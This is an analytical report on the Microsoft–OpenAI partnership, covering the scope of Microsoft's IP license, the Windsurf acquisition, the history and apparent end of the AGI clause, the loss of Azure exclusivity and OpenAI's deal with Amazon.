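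By then OpenAI had agreed to buy io, a device startup co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Under the terms Axios described, Microsoft, which makes Surface computers and the Xbox, could have gained rights to the designs of whatever OpenAI and Ive built. OpenAI has continued to pursue hardware since the exclusion took effect. In April 2026 it was reportedly working on a deal with Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026).

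The companies have not defined consumer hardware. The exclusion must at least cover a device's physical design and electronics, but the device would be of little use without a model. If it ran the same model as ChatGPT, Microsoft would almost certainly keep its rights to that model, because putting a model on a device does not make the model hardware. It is less clear whether Microsoft would have rights to a small model that OpenAI built only for the device, or to the device's operating system. A device that OpenAI sold mainly to businesses might not count as consumer hardware.

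### Acquired companies and the Windsurf deal

If a license covers everything OpenAI owns, it also covers the technology of any company OpenAI buys. This can be a problem for a seller that competes with Microsoft, since the sale would give Microsoft access to its technology.

Windsurf, a startup formerly called Codeium, was in this position in 2025. It made an AI coding assistant that competed with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. In early May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By mid-June, Windsurf's technology had become the latest sticking point in talks between OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's restructuring. Axios reported that the companies could make an exception for Windsurf but would have to negotiate it. OpenAI had been suggesting that both companies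 might have less trouble with regulators if Microsoft, which already owned GitHub, did not get Windsurf's technology.

The purchase fell through on 11 July. Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive license to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of his colleagues. Cognition, another AI coding company, bought the rest of the business a few days later.

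Several news organizations reported that Microsoft's rights had complicated OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf, but they differed on which company wanted to keep Microsoft out. In June, Axios reported that OpenAI did. EMARKETER, a market research company, cited similar reporting by The Information that OpenAI wanted to exclude the purchase from its agreement to share revenue and IP with Microsoft. After the deal collapsed, Bloomberg reported that Windsurf wanted to keep Microsoft out, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Swoops in to Make a $2.4 Billion Deal With a Startup*. The Information's *Google to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Staff* cited two people familiar with the discussions, who said that Windsurf's team had raised concerns about OpenAI's duty to share technology with Microsoft.

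These accounts are compatible. The buyer and seller could both have wanted an exception, and under the terms Axios described, they would have needed Microsoft's agreement to get one. Reporting by three separate newsrooms makes it very likely that the license was a real obstacle.

It is less certain that the license caused OpenAI's deal with Windsurf to fail. The Information listed concerns about Microsoft's access "among the reasons" the talks ended, and *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* also treats that access as a partial cause. Of these accounts, only Entrepreneur's summary of Bloomberg presents it as the whole explanation. *Google beats OpenAI to the Windsurf punch* (Nusca, 2025) reports a narrower comment from an OpenAI spokesperson, who confirmed that Windsurf's exclusivity period with OpenAI had expired, leaving Windsurf free to consider other options. Google's offer may also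 have appealed to Windsurf's leaders for reasons unrelated to Microsoft.

The companies did not mention acquisitions when they announced the October 2025 agreement or the April 2026 amendment. If the 2023 rule still applies, a Microsoft competitor considering a sale to OpenAI has the same problem Windsurf had. Ending exclusivity does not solve this, because a non-exclusive license would still give Microsoft access to the competitor's intellectual property. The October agreement's exclusion for consumer devices would help only a company that made them.

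In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI could jointly develop some products with third parties, and they set rules for which clouds could host those products. They did not explain whether Microsoft's license covers OpenAI's share of the resulting technology. OpenAI could not license the third party's share without that party's permission.

### The shorter wording of April 2026

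When the companies amended their agreement in April 2026, they described the scope of the license in a single phrase. Microsoft would continue to have a license to "OpenAI IP for models and products", OpenAI and Microsoft wrote. They did not mention these limits from October:

- the separate, shorter rights to research IP, including internal-only models
- the exclusion of consumer hardware
- the safety guardrails on models that OpenAI develops after AGI
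- the computing limits on models that Microsoft develops with OpenAI's IP in pursuit of AGI

They also left out the list of non-research IP, and with it Microsoft's rights to data center hardware and software.

The short wording by itself seems to mean little, because the companies have used "models and products" at least once before as shorthand for the whole arrangement. In February 2026, after OpenAI announced its funding from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that Microsoft had an exclusive license to "intellectual property across OpenAI models and products". They did not list any of the October limits then either, but they said the terms published in October were unchanged.

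Unlike the February statement, which reassured the public that nothing had changed, the April announcement introduced changes. The companies wrote that the amendment would "simplify" the partnership, which could include removing a category or two. They may equally have meant only the changes they listed, such as the end of Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI.

If the companies did remove the research category, Microsoft might have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential methods and kept only its rights to finished models and products. Or the main license might now cover those methods, since a training method is arguably IP "for models", and Microsoft would then have rights to them for longer than before. The phrase is consistent with either outcome, and also with the research terms never having changed.

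The word "products" in the April phrase cannot settle whether the license still excludes consumer hardware. A device is ordinarily a product, so the phrase would seem to cover devices if the October exclusion had lapsed. But in October the companies also granted rights to "models and products", and they excluded consumer hardware in a separate line.

The one small clue about data center technology is that in April the companies listed "collaborating on next-generation silicon" among the work they were still doing together. This would fit with Microsoft keeping its rights to OpenAI's chip designs, but the companies could also be working together on chips under a separate agreement.

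## How long the rights last and what happened to the AGI clause

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, and reaching AGI would not end it sooner. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board could decide that the company had built AGI, which would have ended at least some of Microsoft's rights. The press calls these terms the AGI clause. The two companies weakened it in October 2025 and removed most of what was left, possibly all of it, in April 2026.

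### Why a license would end at AGI

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, commits the organization to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than it could raise as a charity, so it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI capped investors' returns from that arm, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

The AGI clause put a similar limit on technology. OpenAI would license the systems it built before AGI to Microsoft to pay for research, but the license would exclude AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide what to do with it.

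An AI that could do most paid work might earn a large share of the world's income, and OpenAI's board would struggle to spread the benefits if it had already promised the AI to one company. The board would also find it hard to hold back a dangerous system if Microsoft had a contractual right to a copy.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause that would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void". OpenAI's web page about its corporate structure used to describe a narrower clause, under which Microsoft's licenses covered only pre-AGI technology. Under that version, Microsoft could have kept using every earlier model, and Copilot would have kept working, but Microsoft would have had no right to the new system. The narrower version is probably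 closer to the contract, since OpenAI had signed the contract and had planned from the start to license "pre-AGI technologies".

### Two tests for AGI

The 2019 contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The wording is almost identical to the charter's. It describes a goal well enough, but it is vague for a test that could decide who has rights to the technology.

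One difficulty is that "most" could be measured by wages or by jobs. In an economy with 40 desk workers who earn $100,000 each and 60 manual workers who earn $40,000 each, a program that outperforms every desk worker but cannot do manual work would cover 62.5 percent of the wages but only 40 percent of the jobs. It would therefore do most of the valuable work only if the measure is wages. The definition also leaves open whether a system has to beat the average worker or the best one.

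OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, as Fortune reported.

The companies added a financial test when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The Information reported the test in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder calls the test "Sufficient AGI" and puts Microsoft's own maximum at $92 billion at the time. The two figures are compatible if Microsoft's entitlement made up most of the total.

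Defining AGI by a profit figure makes more sense given the limit on investors' returns. If OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay early investors their maximum return, OpenAI could in principle pay them off and keep the technology. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI writing its investors a check for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to working for humanity.

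But the AI only had to be capable of generating the profits, so Microsoft could have lost its exclusive rights while it was still waiting for most of the money. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. Any claim that its systems could earn $100 billion would therefore have rested on a forecast. Microsoft's one important protection was that it had to approve the method OpenAI used to make the determination.

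It is unclear how the financial test fitted with the 2019 definition. The Information describes the test as a condition that any AGI had to meet, which would mean OpenAI's board could not have declared AGI without using a method Microsoft had approved. The Decoder describes a determination that would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, which leaves room for the board to declare AGI separately under the 2019 wording. The Decoder's version fits better with what happened next, because Microsoft would have had little to worry about in 2025 if every declaration had required a method it had agreed to.

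One report does not fit either version. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. But when the companies extended the license in October 2025, they wrote that it "now includes models post-AGI", which suggests Microsoft did not already have those rights.

### The dispute of 2025

Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The definition was loose, OpenAI's board decided whether it had been met, and OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that it had. Microsoft had meanwhile built its main products around OpenAI's models.

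The contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI itself until 2030, according to The Decoder's account of a Wall Street Journal report. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2026, for example, Microsoft could have lost the right to OpenAI's best system and still been unable to build a rival for four years.

Microsoft pushed to remove the clause and OpenAI refused, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft and OpenAI in Standoff Over AGI Access Clause*. OpenAI could defend the clause on principle, because the nonprofit had insisted on it from the beginning and Microsoft had accepted it in 2019. The clause also gave OpenAI leverage to seek more independence. Microsoft had a reason to negotiate as long as a declaration of AGI was possible, even if OpenAI never intended to make one.

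A few months earlier, in December 2024, The Information reported that both companies were considering removing the clause as part of OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure. This suggests that OpenAI was willing to give up the clause in negotiations. It may have changed its mind later, or it may have wanted better terms. If OpenAI had seen the clause purely as a safeguard for humanity, it presumably would not have considered dropping it to make a restructuring easier.

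Microsoft's best argument was that a company should not be the sole judge of a milestone that frees it from its own obligations. Nadella proposed a much harder test, which was whether the world economy was growing by 10 percent a year instead of the usual 3 percent or so. Outsiders can measure that, but the test also suited Microsoft. New technology takes years to spread through an economy, so Microsoft would have kept its rights long after a system first met the 2019 definition.

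OpenAI's threat had limits. US courts generally expect a party to use its discretion under a contract in good faith, so Microsoft could have challenged an AGI declaration that looked like a pretext. OpenAI also depended on Azure for much of its computing and needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. It could have lost as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. That deadline put more pressure on OpenAI than on Microsoft.

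### The October 2025 compromise

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The agreement set different terms for different types of Microsoft's rights.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, two years longer than before, and would include models that OpenAI built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI and Microsoft did not describe the guardrails. Microsoft's rights to research IP, meaning OpenAI's confidential development methods and internal-only models, would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

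This division protected Microsoft's access to finished models, which it needed most because Copilot runs on them and Microsoft could not replace them quickly. Microsoft could still sell a post-AGI model, but once OpenAI had AGI, it would no longer have to share the research methods that matter more for building a more powerful one. The clause therefore kept some of its original purpose.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, which removed the worst part of its earlier position.

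OpenAI still had reasons to declare AGI after October, because Microsoft's exclusive rights, the Azure API exclusivity and the revenue share would all end at AGI. Microsoft had just as much reason to hope that the panel would reject such a declaration. The companies did not announce who would choose the panel's experts, how many there would be, how long they could take, what evidence OpenAI would have to provide or whether either company could appeal. No one is publicly known to have served on the panel.

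The definition the panel would have applied is also unknown. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies wrote that the "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, but they did not say what it was (OpenAI, 2026). The $100 billion test could hardly have survived in its 2023 form, because it depended on the maximum profits that investors were entitled to, and the recapitalization had given them ordinary shares, which have no maximum. The companies may have replaced it with a fixed sum or gone back to the 2019 wording.

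The October statement tied different terms to different AGI events. The revenue share and research rights lasted until the panel verified AGI. The computing limits on models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's IP applied until AGI was declared, which only OpenAI could do. The exclusive rights lasted until AGI, with no mention of declaration or verification. The contract is presumably more precise, but these differences could have mattered a lot if the panel had taken a year to reach a decision.

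### Whether the April 2026 amendment ended the clause

Several writers concluded on the day of the April announcement that the AGI clause was gone. Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the companies had dropped it and that "there's no independent panel" anymore. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, also concluded that the "until AGI" condition was gone. Willison agreed but added "as far as I can tell".

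All three relied mainly on the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which OpenAI and Microsoft used when they wrote that OpenAI's revenue share payments would continue through 2030. AGI is plainly a kind of technology progress, so declaring AGI can no longer stop those payments. But the phrase applies only to the payments, and the October agreement had also made several other terms depend on AGI.

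Two of those terms no longer apply. Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until AGI, but the companies ended them in April. The companies also let OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud, which ended the Azure API exclusivity. The main license has an end date and no AGI condition, but that was already true in October, so it isn't evidence of a change in April.

The companies did not mention the remaining terms in April: the research rights, the computing limits on Microsoft's own AGI work and the guardrails on post-AGI models. They did not mention the panel either. Field's statement that the panel no longer exists is therefore an inference, but a sensible one, because the panel would have little left to decide with the payments and exclusivity settled.

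There is also reason to think the research condition survived. OpenAI's methods are among its most valuable secrets, and only six months earlier it had negotiated the right to stop sharing them once AGI was reached. If OpenAI had given up that right, or Microsoft had given up its access to the methods altogether, the change would have been big enough to announce.

The best evidence that the whole clause is gone came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler,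 2026).

Brockman helps run one of the two companies in the contract, and his remark covers AGI in general, not just the payments. But it is a reporter's paraphrase of an answer at a press briefing, and he might have been thinking only of the money and the exclusivity. His willingness to talk so freely is perhaps as informative as the answer, because a year earlier an OpenAI president telling reporters that AGI had arrived would have alarmed Microsoft's lawyers. Siegler treats AGI as a marketing term by this point and sees no downside for OpenAI in using it.

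Microsoft offers Astra to its own customers through Foundry, its platform for businesses that build software with AI models, so Brockman's comments did not cut off Microsoft's access. This does not establish what happened to the clause in April, because Microsoft would have had rights to Astra under the October agreement even if the panel had verified it as AGI.

The parts of the AGI clause that affected payments and exclusivity no longer apply, and the clause no longer puts Microsoft's main license at risk. The condition on research rights is probably gone too, if Brockman meant what he seemed to mean. If it still applies, it can matter only until the end of 2030, when those rights were due to end anyway.

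### A worked case: AGI in July 2028

The table shows what would happen to Microsoft's position under each version of the contract if OpenAI declared AGI in July 2028. It assumes that each version is still in force and that, where the terms require an expert panel to verify the declaration, the panel does so the same month.

| | Terms before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
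|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to models and products | No right to the AGI system; rights to earlier models probably continue through 2030 | Continue through 2032 and include post-AGI models, with safety guardrails | Continue through 2032 |
| Research rights | Probably none to the methods behind AGI; unclear for older methods | End in July 2028 | Unknown. They may end in July 2028 or continue through 2030, or the amendment may already have changed them |
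| Exclusivity | Ends for AGI; unclear for earlier models | Ends in July 2028 | Already ended in April 2026 |
| Revenue share from OpenAI | Probably stops for sales of AGI, and perhaps altogether | Ends in July 2028, though Microsoft may receive some money already owed after that | Continues through 2030 unless the total reaches the cap first |

The column for the oldest terms is the least certain because it depends on the narrower account of the clause. If Willison's description is right, Microsoft would have lost everything in the first row, including the models Copilot was already running on.

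Microsoft's main license improved most in October 2025. Before then, an AGI declaration in 2028 would have shut Microsoft out of the most valuable system OpenAI had ever made. The October change removed that risk, and the April amendment did not improve on that protection. If AGI were declared in 2028, the amendment's clearest benefit to Microsoft would be about two and a half more years of revenue share.

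Those extra years may be worth less than they seem. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the total cap at $38 billion and estimates that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. If that is right, the payments would stop at about the same time whether or not AGI is declared, so OpenAI gave up very little by agreeing to keep paying after a declaration.

OpenAI benefits more from the amendment if AGI comes late or never. The October statement gave no end date for the revenue share other than the panel's verification of AGI. Unless the contract also contained the 2030 limit that Nadella mentioned to investors, OpenAI might have had to keep paying until the panel verified AGI. The April amendment set a final year and a maximum total for the payments. OpenAI also no longer has to prove that it has built AGI to license its models to Microsoft's competitors.

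An AGI declaration in 2031 would change almost nothing under the current terms. The research rights and the payments would already have ended, and Microsoft would keep its non-exclusive license until the end of 2032.

### What "through 2032" means

In ordinary American usage, "through 2032" includes the whole year, so the license would end on 31 December 2032. If the contract counted in Microsoft's financial years, which end on 30 June, the license would end six months earlier, but the companies have given no sign that the contract does this.

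It is unclear whether Microsoft would have to stop using OpenAI's technology at the end of 2032. The contract could end Microsoft's right to use the technology then, or it could give Microsoft rights to everything OpenAI develops by that date and let it keep using that technology afterward. Both arrangements are common in technology licensing. The companies wrote in October that the "IP rights" themselves run through 2032, which suggests that Microsoft would have to stop. But The Information's source described the older deal as covering technology that OpenAI "develops by 2030", which sounds more like the second arrangement.

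If Microsoft has to stop using OpenAI's models, the contract probably requires it to delete or return its copies of the weights. Compliance would be hard to check, because Microsoft may have copies in data centers around the world. Contracts often deal with this by requiring an executive to certify that the company has destroyed its copies, but it is not known whether this one does.

Models that Microsoft has changed are more complicated. Suppose that in 2031 it fine-tunes an OpenAI model on millions of spreadsheets. The new model mixes both companies' work in a way nobody can separate. Microsoft might own its improvements and still have no right to run the result. Engineers sometimes leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that works alongside them. Microsoft could keep an adapter after 2032, but the adapter would be useless without the model it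 was made for.

Microsoft could also use an OpenAI model to write millions of sample answers and train a separate model on them. The new model would contain none of OpenAI's weights, so an order to delete copies might not cover it. The contract may restrict this kind of training or set rules for the resulting models, but the companies have not published any such terms.

Microsoft's customers may also have contracts that outlast the license. A bank that signs a three-year contract for Copilot in 2031, for example, will expect the service to work in 2034. Licenses often include a period after the end date in which the licensee can honor existing contracts and move customers to something else. Without one, Microsoft would have to replace OpenAI's models in its products before the end of 2032 or write its customer contracts so that it could switch models at any time. Models on customers' own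 computers would be harder to deal with, because Microsoft could not turn them off in a data center.

Losing its copies of old models might not hurt Microsoft much, because AI models have been going out of date quickly and a model from 2032 may have little commercial value by 2034. Microsoft would lose more by having no right to OpenAI's next models. The companies have not announced any option to renew, but they moved the end date once, from 2030 to 2032, and could do so again.

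## What exclusivity meant and why it ended

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft gave up the exclusivity of its license to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI gained the right to sell its products on any cloud. OpenAI had made Microsoft three separate promises, which began and ended at different times, but many reports described both changes as the end of a single exclusive partnership. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), for example, dates the partnership from Microsoft's 2019 investment, though the exclusivity the companies announced that year concerned computing power.

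### The three promises

| What OpenAI promised | Began | Loosened | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| To license its intellectual property to no one else | September 2020 for GPT-3; by January 2023 for its technology in general | No announced change before the end | April 2026 |
| To offer its API only on Azure | In practice 2020, when the API launched; Microsoft listed it as a separate term in January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
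| To get its computing power only from Microsoft | July 2019 | January 2025 | October 2025 |

Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing ended first. In January 2025 a right of first refusal replaced it, giving Microsoft the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI wanted. By July, OpenAI's published list of suppliers also included Oracle, CoreWeave and Google Cloud, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (2025). Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in the October 2025 agreement, and within a week OpenAI had signed a $38 billion computing deal with Amazon.

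None of this let OpenAI sell its API on those companies' clouds. OpenAI could train a model on Oracle's machines, but developers' requests to the finished model still had to go to Azure. The October agreement made one exception, letting OpenAI serve US government national security customers on any cloud.

In July 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries* reported that OpenAI would use Google's machines for both ChatGPT and the API in several countries, including the US and Japan. This is hard to reconcile with Azure's exclusivity over the API. Microsoft may have agreed to it because it could not supply enough capacity itself. Or the exclusivity may have covered only which cloud company could offer the API to customers, not whose machines ran it.

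### How OpenAI could sell what it had licensed exclusively

OpenAI had kept the right to sell its own technology, so "exclusive" meant that Microsoft was the only other company with a license. A business that wanted to build on a GPT model could buy API access from either company, and its requests went to Azure either way. In a joint statement that OpenAI published in February 2026, the companies confirmed that customers could buy the API "from Microsoft or directly from OpenAI".

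Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) says Microsoft gave up an exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. This is accurate only if "exclusive" means that Microsoft was the only seller other than OpenAI itself, which had sold the models all along.

The promises mattered most to businesses that kept their data and software with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, and wanted to use OpenAI's models there. To run the models itself and sell access to them, Amazon would need its own copy of the weights and permission to use them, which the exclusive license presumably ruled out. If OpenAI instead ran the API on machines rented from Amazon, it would break its promise to keep the API exclusive to Azure.

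ChatGPT was easier to move to another cloud because it is a finished product, not an API. The October 2025 agreement also let any cloud host products that OpenAI developed jointly with other companies, except API products, which had to run on Azure. Four months later, OpenAI and Amazon announced a product that was hard to classify as API or non-API.

### The Amazon deal

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company, starting with $15 billion, with the other $35 billion to follow once certain conditions were met. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the investment was part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion, and that Amazon's commitment to the remaining $35 billion would lapse if the cloud partnership ended.

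OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion with AWS over eight years, including on about two gigawatts of capacity from Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The companies also planned three kinds of product:

- a "Stateful Runtime Environment", a service for running AI agents on Bedrock, the part of AWS that sells access to AI models
- sales of Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform, with AWS as the only outside cloud company to distribute it
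- customized OpenAI models for Amazon's teams to use in Amazon's own consumer and business products

In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that Microsoft kept its exclusive license and that their agreements had always allowed for partnerships like the one with Amazon. Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" API calls, including any that resulted from OpenAI's work with Amazon. OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, would stay on Azure.

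For Frontier, this seems to mean that AWS could sell the product while Azure ran it. But OpenAI also announced that the Trainium capacity would support demand for Frontier, which suggests that at least some of the product would run on Amazon's machines. The two announcements came out on the same day, and neither explains how these statements fit together.

### Stateless and stateful

Suppose a shop uses an AI model to handle refunds. A customer complains about a broken lamp, and the shop's software sends the complaint to the model through a stateless API. The model answers but keeps no record of the exchange, so when the customer writes again, the software has to send the whole conversation along with the new message.

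A stateful service itself stores the conversation, the result of looking up the order and the fact that a manager has yet to approve the refund, so it can continue the next day where it stopped. OpenAI argued in *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that stateless APIs leave developers to build all of this themselves.

The difference is real for developers, but it is less clear inside the service. Each time the refund agent has to decide what to do next, the stateful service sends a model the relevant history and gets an answer, much as the shop's own software would. If those internal requests count as stateless API calls, they had to run on Azure even though the customer had bought an Amazon service. If only the product the customer buys counts, the runtime was not an API product and could run on AWS.

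Both companies could cite their published statements. OpenAI could point out that the February statement reserved only stateless calls for Azure. Microsoft could reply that the October terms had reserved API products without using the word "stateless", and that the February statement covered any stateless call resulting from the Amazon partnership. OpenAI's reading would also have made Azure's API exclusivity less valuable over time, because businesses were moving from single questions and answers to agents.

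### Microsoft's threat to sue

On 18 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI. Reuters relayed the report but could not immediately verify it (Tanna, 2026, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*). The dispute was about whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS without breaking its promise to use Azure. Microsoft executives reportedly thought the planned approach would not work technically and would violate "the spirit, if not the letter" of the contract.

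That phrase suggests some doubt about Microsoft's legal position, since a court would start with the letter. Another of the newspaper's sources, who was familiar with Microsoft's position, was more confident: "We will sue them if they breach it." The companies were in talks to settle the matter before Frontier launched on AWS.

Microsoft's public comment was milder but still pointed. A spokesperson repeated the February wording about stateless APIs and called it a "legal obligation" that Microsoft was confident OpenAI would respect, according to the Reuters text in Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026). Amazon and OpenAI, for their part, had said they were building a system that worked around the Microsoft contract, as Jackson (2026) reported in *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?*

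Microsoft never sued, as Foley noted in April. A lawsuit would have been risky for everyone. OpenAI could have lost the second part of Amazon's investment if a court had blocked their partnership. Microsoft owned more than a quarter of OpenAI and would have been suing it shortly before the two were due in court as co-defendants in Musk's lawsuit.

### The April 2026 amendment

The amendment now lets OpenAI "serve all its products to customers across any cloud provider", according to OpenAI and Microsoft, so the dispute over whether a product is stateless, stateful or an API no longer matters. It also made Microsoft's license non-exclusive, which removed the other obstacle to Amazon running the models itself.

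*Microsoft, OpenAI Change Partnership Yet Again*, an article on the technology site Thurrott, presents the October 2025 terms as new, including the Azure API exclusivity that the companies had just ended. Some readers may therefore have missed how much had changed.

Microsoft kept one advantage over other cloud providers, which is that Azure still gets OpenAI's products first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. This exception affects only the order in which clouds get a product. Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious* describes the exception as the condition for OpenAI to work with other companies at all, but OpenAI is allowed to do that whether or not the exception applies.

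The wording of the exception is strange because "and" normally means that both conditions have to hold. Several reporters replaced it. Foley wrote "unable or unwilling", and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* has "cannot or chooses not to". The choice of word changes the result in two of four possible situations:

| Microsoft's position on a new product | Exception needs both conditions | Exception needs either condition |
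|---|---|---|
| Can support it and wants to | Azure first | Azure first |
| Can support it but refuses | Azure first, though Azure will not carry it | OpenAI may launch elsewhere first |
| Cannot support it yet but wants to | Azure first, so OpenAI waits | OpenAI may launch elsewhere first |
| Cannot support it and does not want to | OpenAI may launch elsewhere first | OpenAI may launch elsewhere first |

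If the exception applies only when both conditions are met, Microsoft could hold up a product just by refusing to carry it. OpenAI is unlikely to have agreed to that, and courts tend to avoid readings with such odd results.

The companies are more likely to argue about a product that Microsoft wants to support but cannot yet. Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, takes the "and" between "cannot" and "chooses not to" literally and concludes that Microsoft still has "a right of first refusal of sorts". On this reading, "cannot" describes Azure today and "chooses not to" describes Microsoft's decision about whether to add the missing support. Siegler suggests that the first dispute may involve a product built around Amazon's or Google's own chips. Microsoft could promise to match it on Azure within a year, and OpenAI would then have to decide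 whether it was obliged to wait.

The reporters' "or" gives sensible results in all four situations, so it is probably closer to how the companies expect the term to work. But it is a paraphrase, and Siegler's reading fits the published words better. Lawyers can disagree about "and" even in carefully drafted texts, as when the US Supreme Court split six to three in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) over its meaning in a sentencing law. The contract may be clearer than the announcement, and may set a deadline for Microsoft to decide.

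The companies also left out how long Azure's head start lasts. Microsoft began offering GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Sweetman and Moneypenny, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and Amazon followed five days later, on 8 September. A few days may help Microsoft with publicity, but they would hardly matter to a large company that takes months to choose a supplier.

### Who gained from the change

Investors initially thought Microsoft had lost. Its shares fell about 3 percent on the day of the announcement, The Next Web reported. Exclusivity had helped Azure's sales in the early years of the AI boom, according to Bloomberg. A business that wanted OpenAI's models from a large cloud provider had to use Azure, and it might then also pay Microsoft for storage, databases and security. Amazon can now offer the same models to customers who have never used Azure.

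Microsoft gave up less than this suggests, because its exclusivity was already losing value. The exclusivity was due to end once AGI was reached, and OpenAI had found a type of product that might escape the Azure requirement. Suing to defend its exclusivity could have taken Microsoft years. Microsoft instead traded it for a guaranteed saving, since it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models. It also kept the license that Copilot depends on.

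Microsoft also benefits as a shareholder when OpenAI sells more through Amazon. Siegler estimates that new funding has diluted Microsoft's stake to around 25 percent. At that level, every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value adds about $25 billion to Microsoft's holding. OpenAI also remains a very large Azure customer. Foley reports that its commitments made up 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders at the end of 2025.

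Analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI, quoted by Axios, thought the companies had been moving apart anyway. Microsoft wanted to offer models from several developers, and OpenAI wanted more places to sell. David Berry, an analyst who works with Foley, saw an advantage for Microsoft, which can choose the best models on the market, while OpenAI has to keep making one of the best if it wants cloud providers to carry it.

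OpenAI needed the change more urgently. Its competitor Anthropic already sold Claude models through AWS, and many businesses prefer to buy AI from the cloud company that holds their data. OpenAI was also preparing for a stock market listing, and a threatened lawsuit from its largest cloud supplier would have been awkward to disclose to investors. In return, OpenAI gave up some revenue, as Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) points out, and it still has to offer its products on Azure first.

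Reports differ on what Microsoft received for giving up exclusivity. Bloomberg says it was the end of Microsoft's payments, while Siegler thinks it was the end of the AGI clause. Microsoft got both, so the accounts are compatible. Siegler also argues that the amendment was entirely about AWS. The timing strongly supports this, because Amazon announced at an event in San Francisco the next day that it would sell OpenAI's models.

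### Sales on other clouds since April 2026

On 28 April, Amazon (2026) began a limited preview of OpenAI's models, the coding agent Codex, and Bedrock Managed Agents, the new name for the runtime announced in February. In June it opened GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex to all Bedrock customers at the prices OpenAI charges directly, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). Amazon added three versions of GPT-5.6 in July, two cybersecurity models for approved customers in August, and Astra in September.

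Customers can also count what they spend on the models toward existing commitments to AWS. Large companies often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider over several years in return for lower prices. If a company has promised Amazon $10 million and has spent only $8 million, it can spend the remaining $2 million on OpenAI's models without asking for a new budget. If it bought the same models through Azure, it would have to pay for them on top of the $10 million.

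OpenAI (2026) announced on 10 June that Oracle's customers would similarly be able to spend their Oracle credits on OpenAI's models and Codex within weeks. The announcement mostly covers purchasing and does not make clear whether the models run on Oracle's machines.

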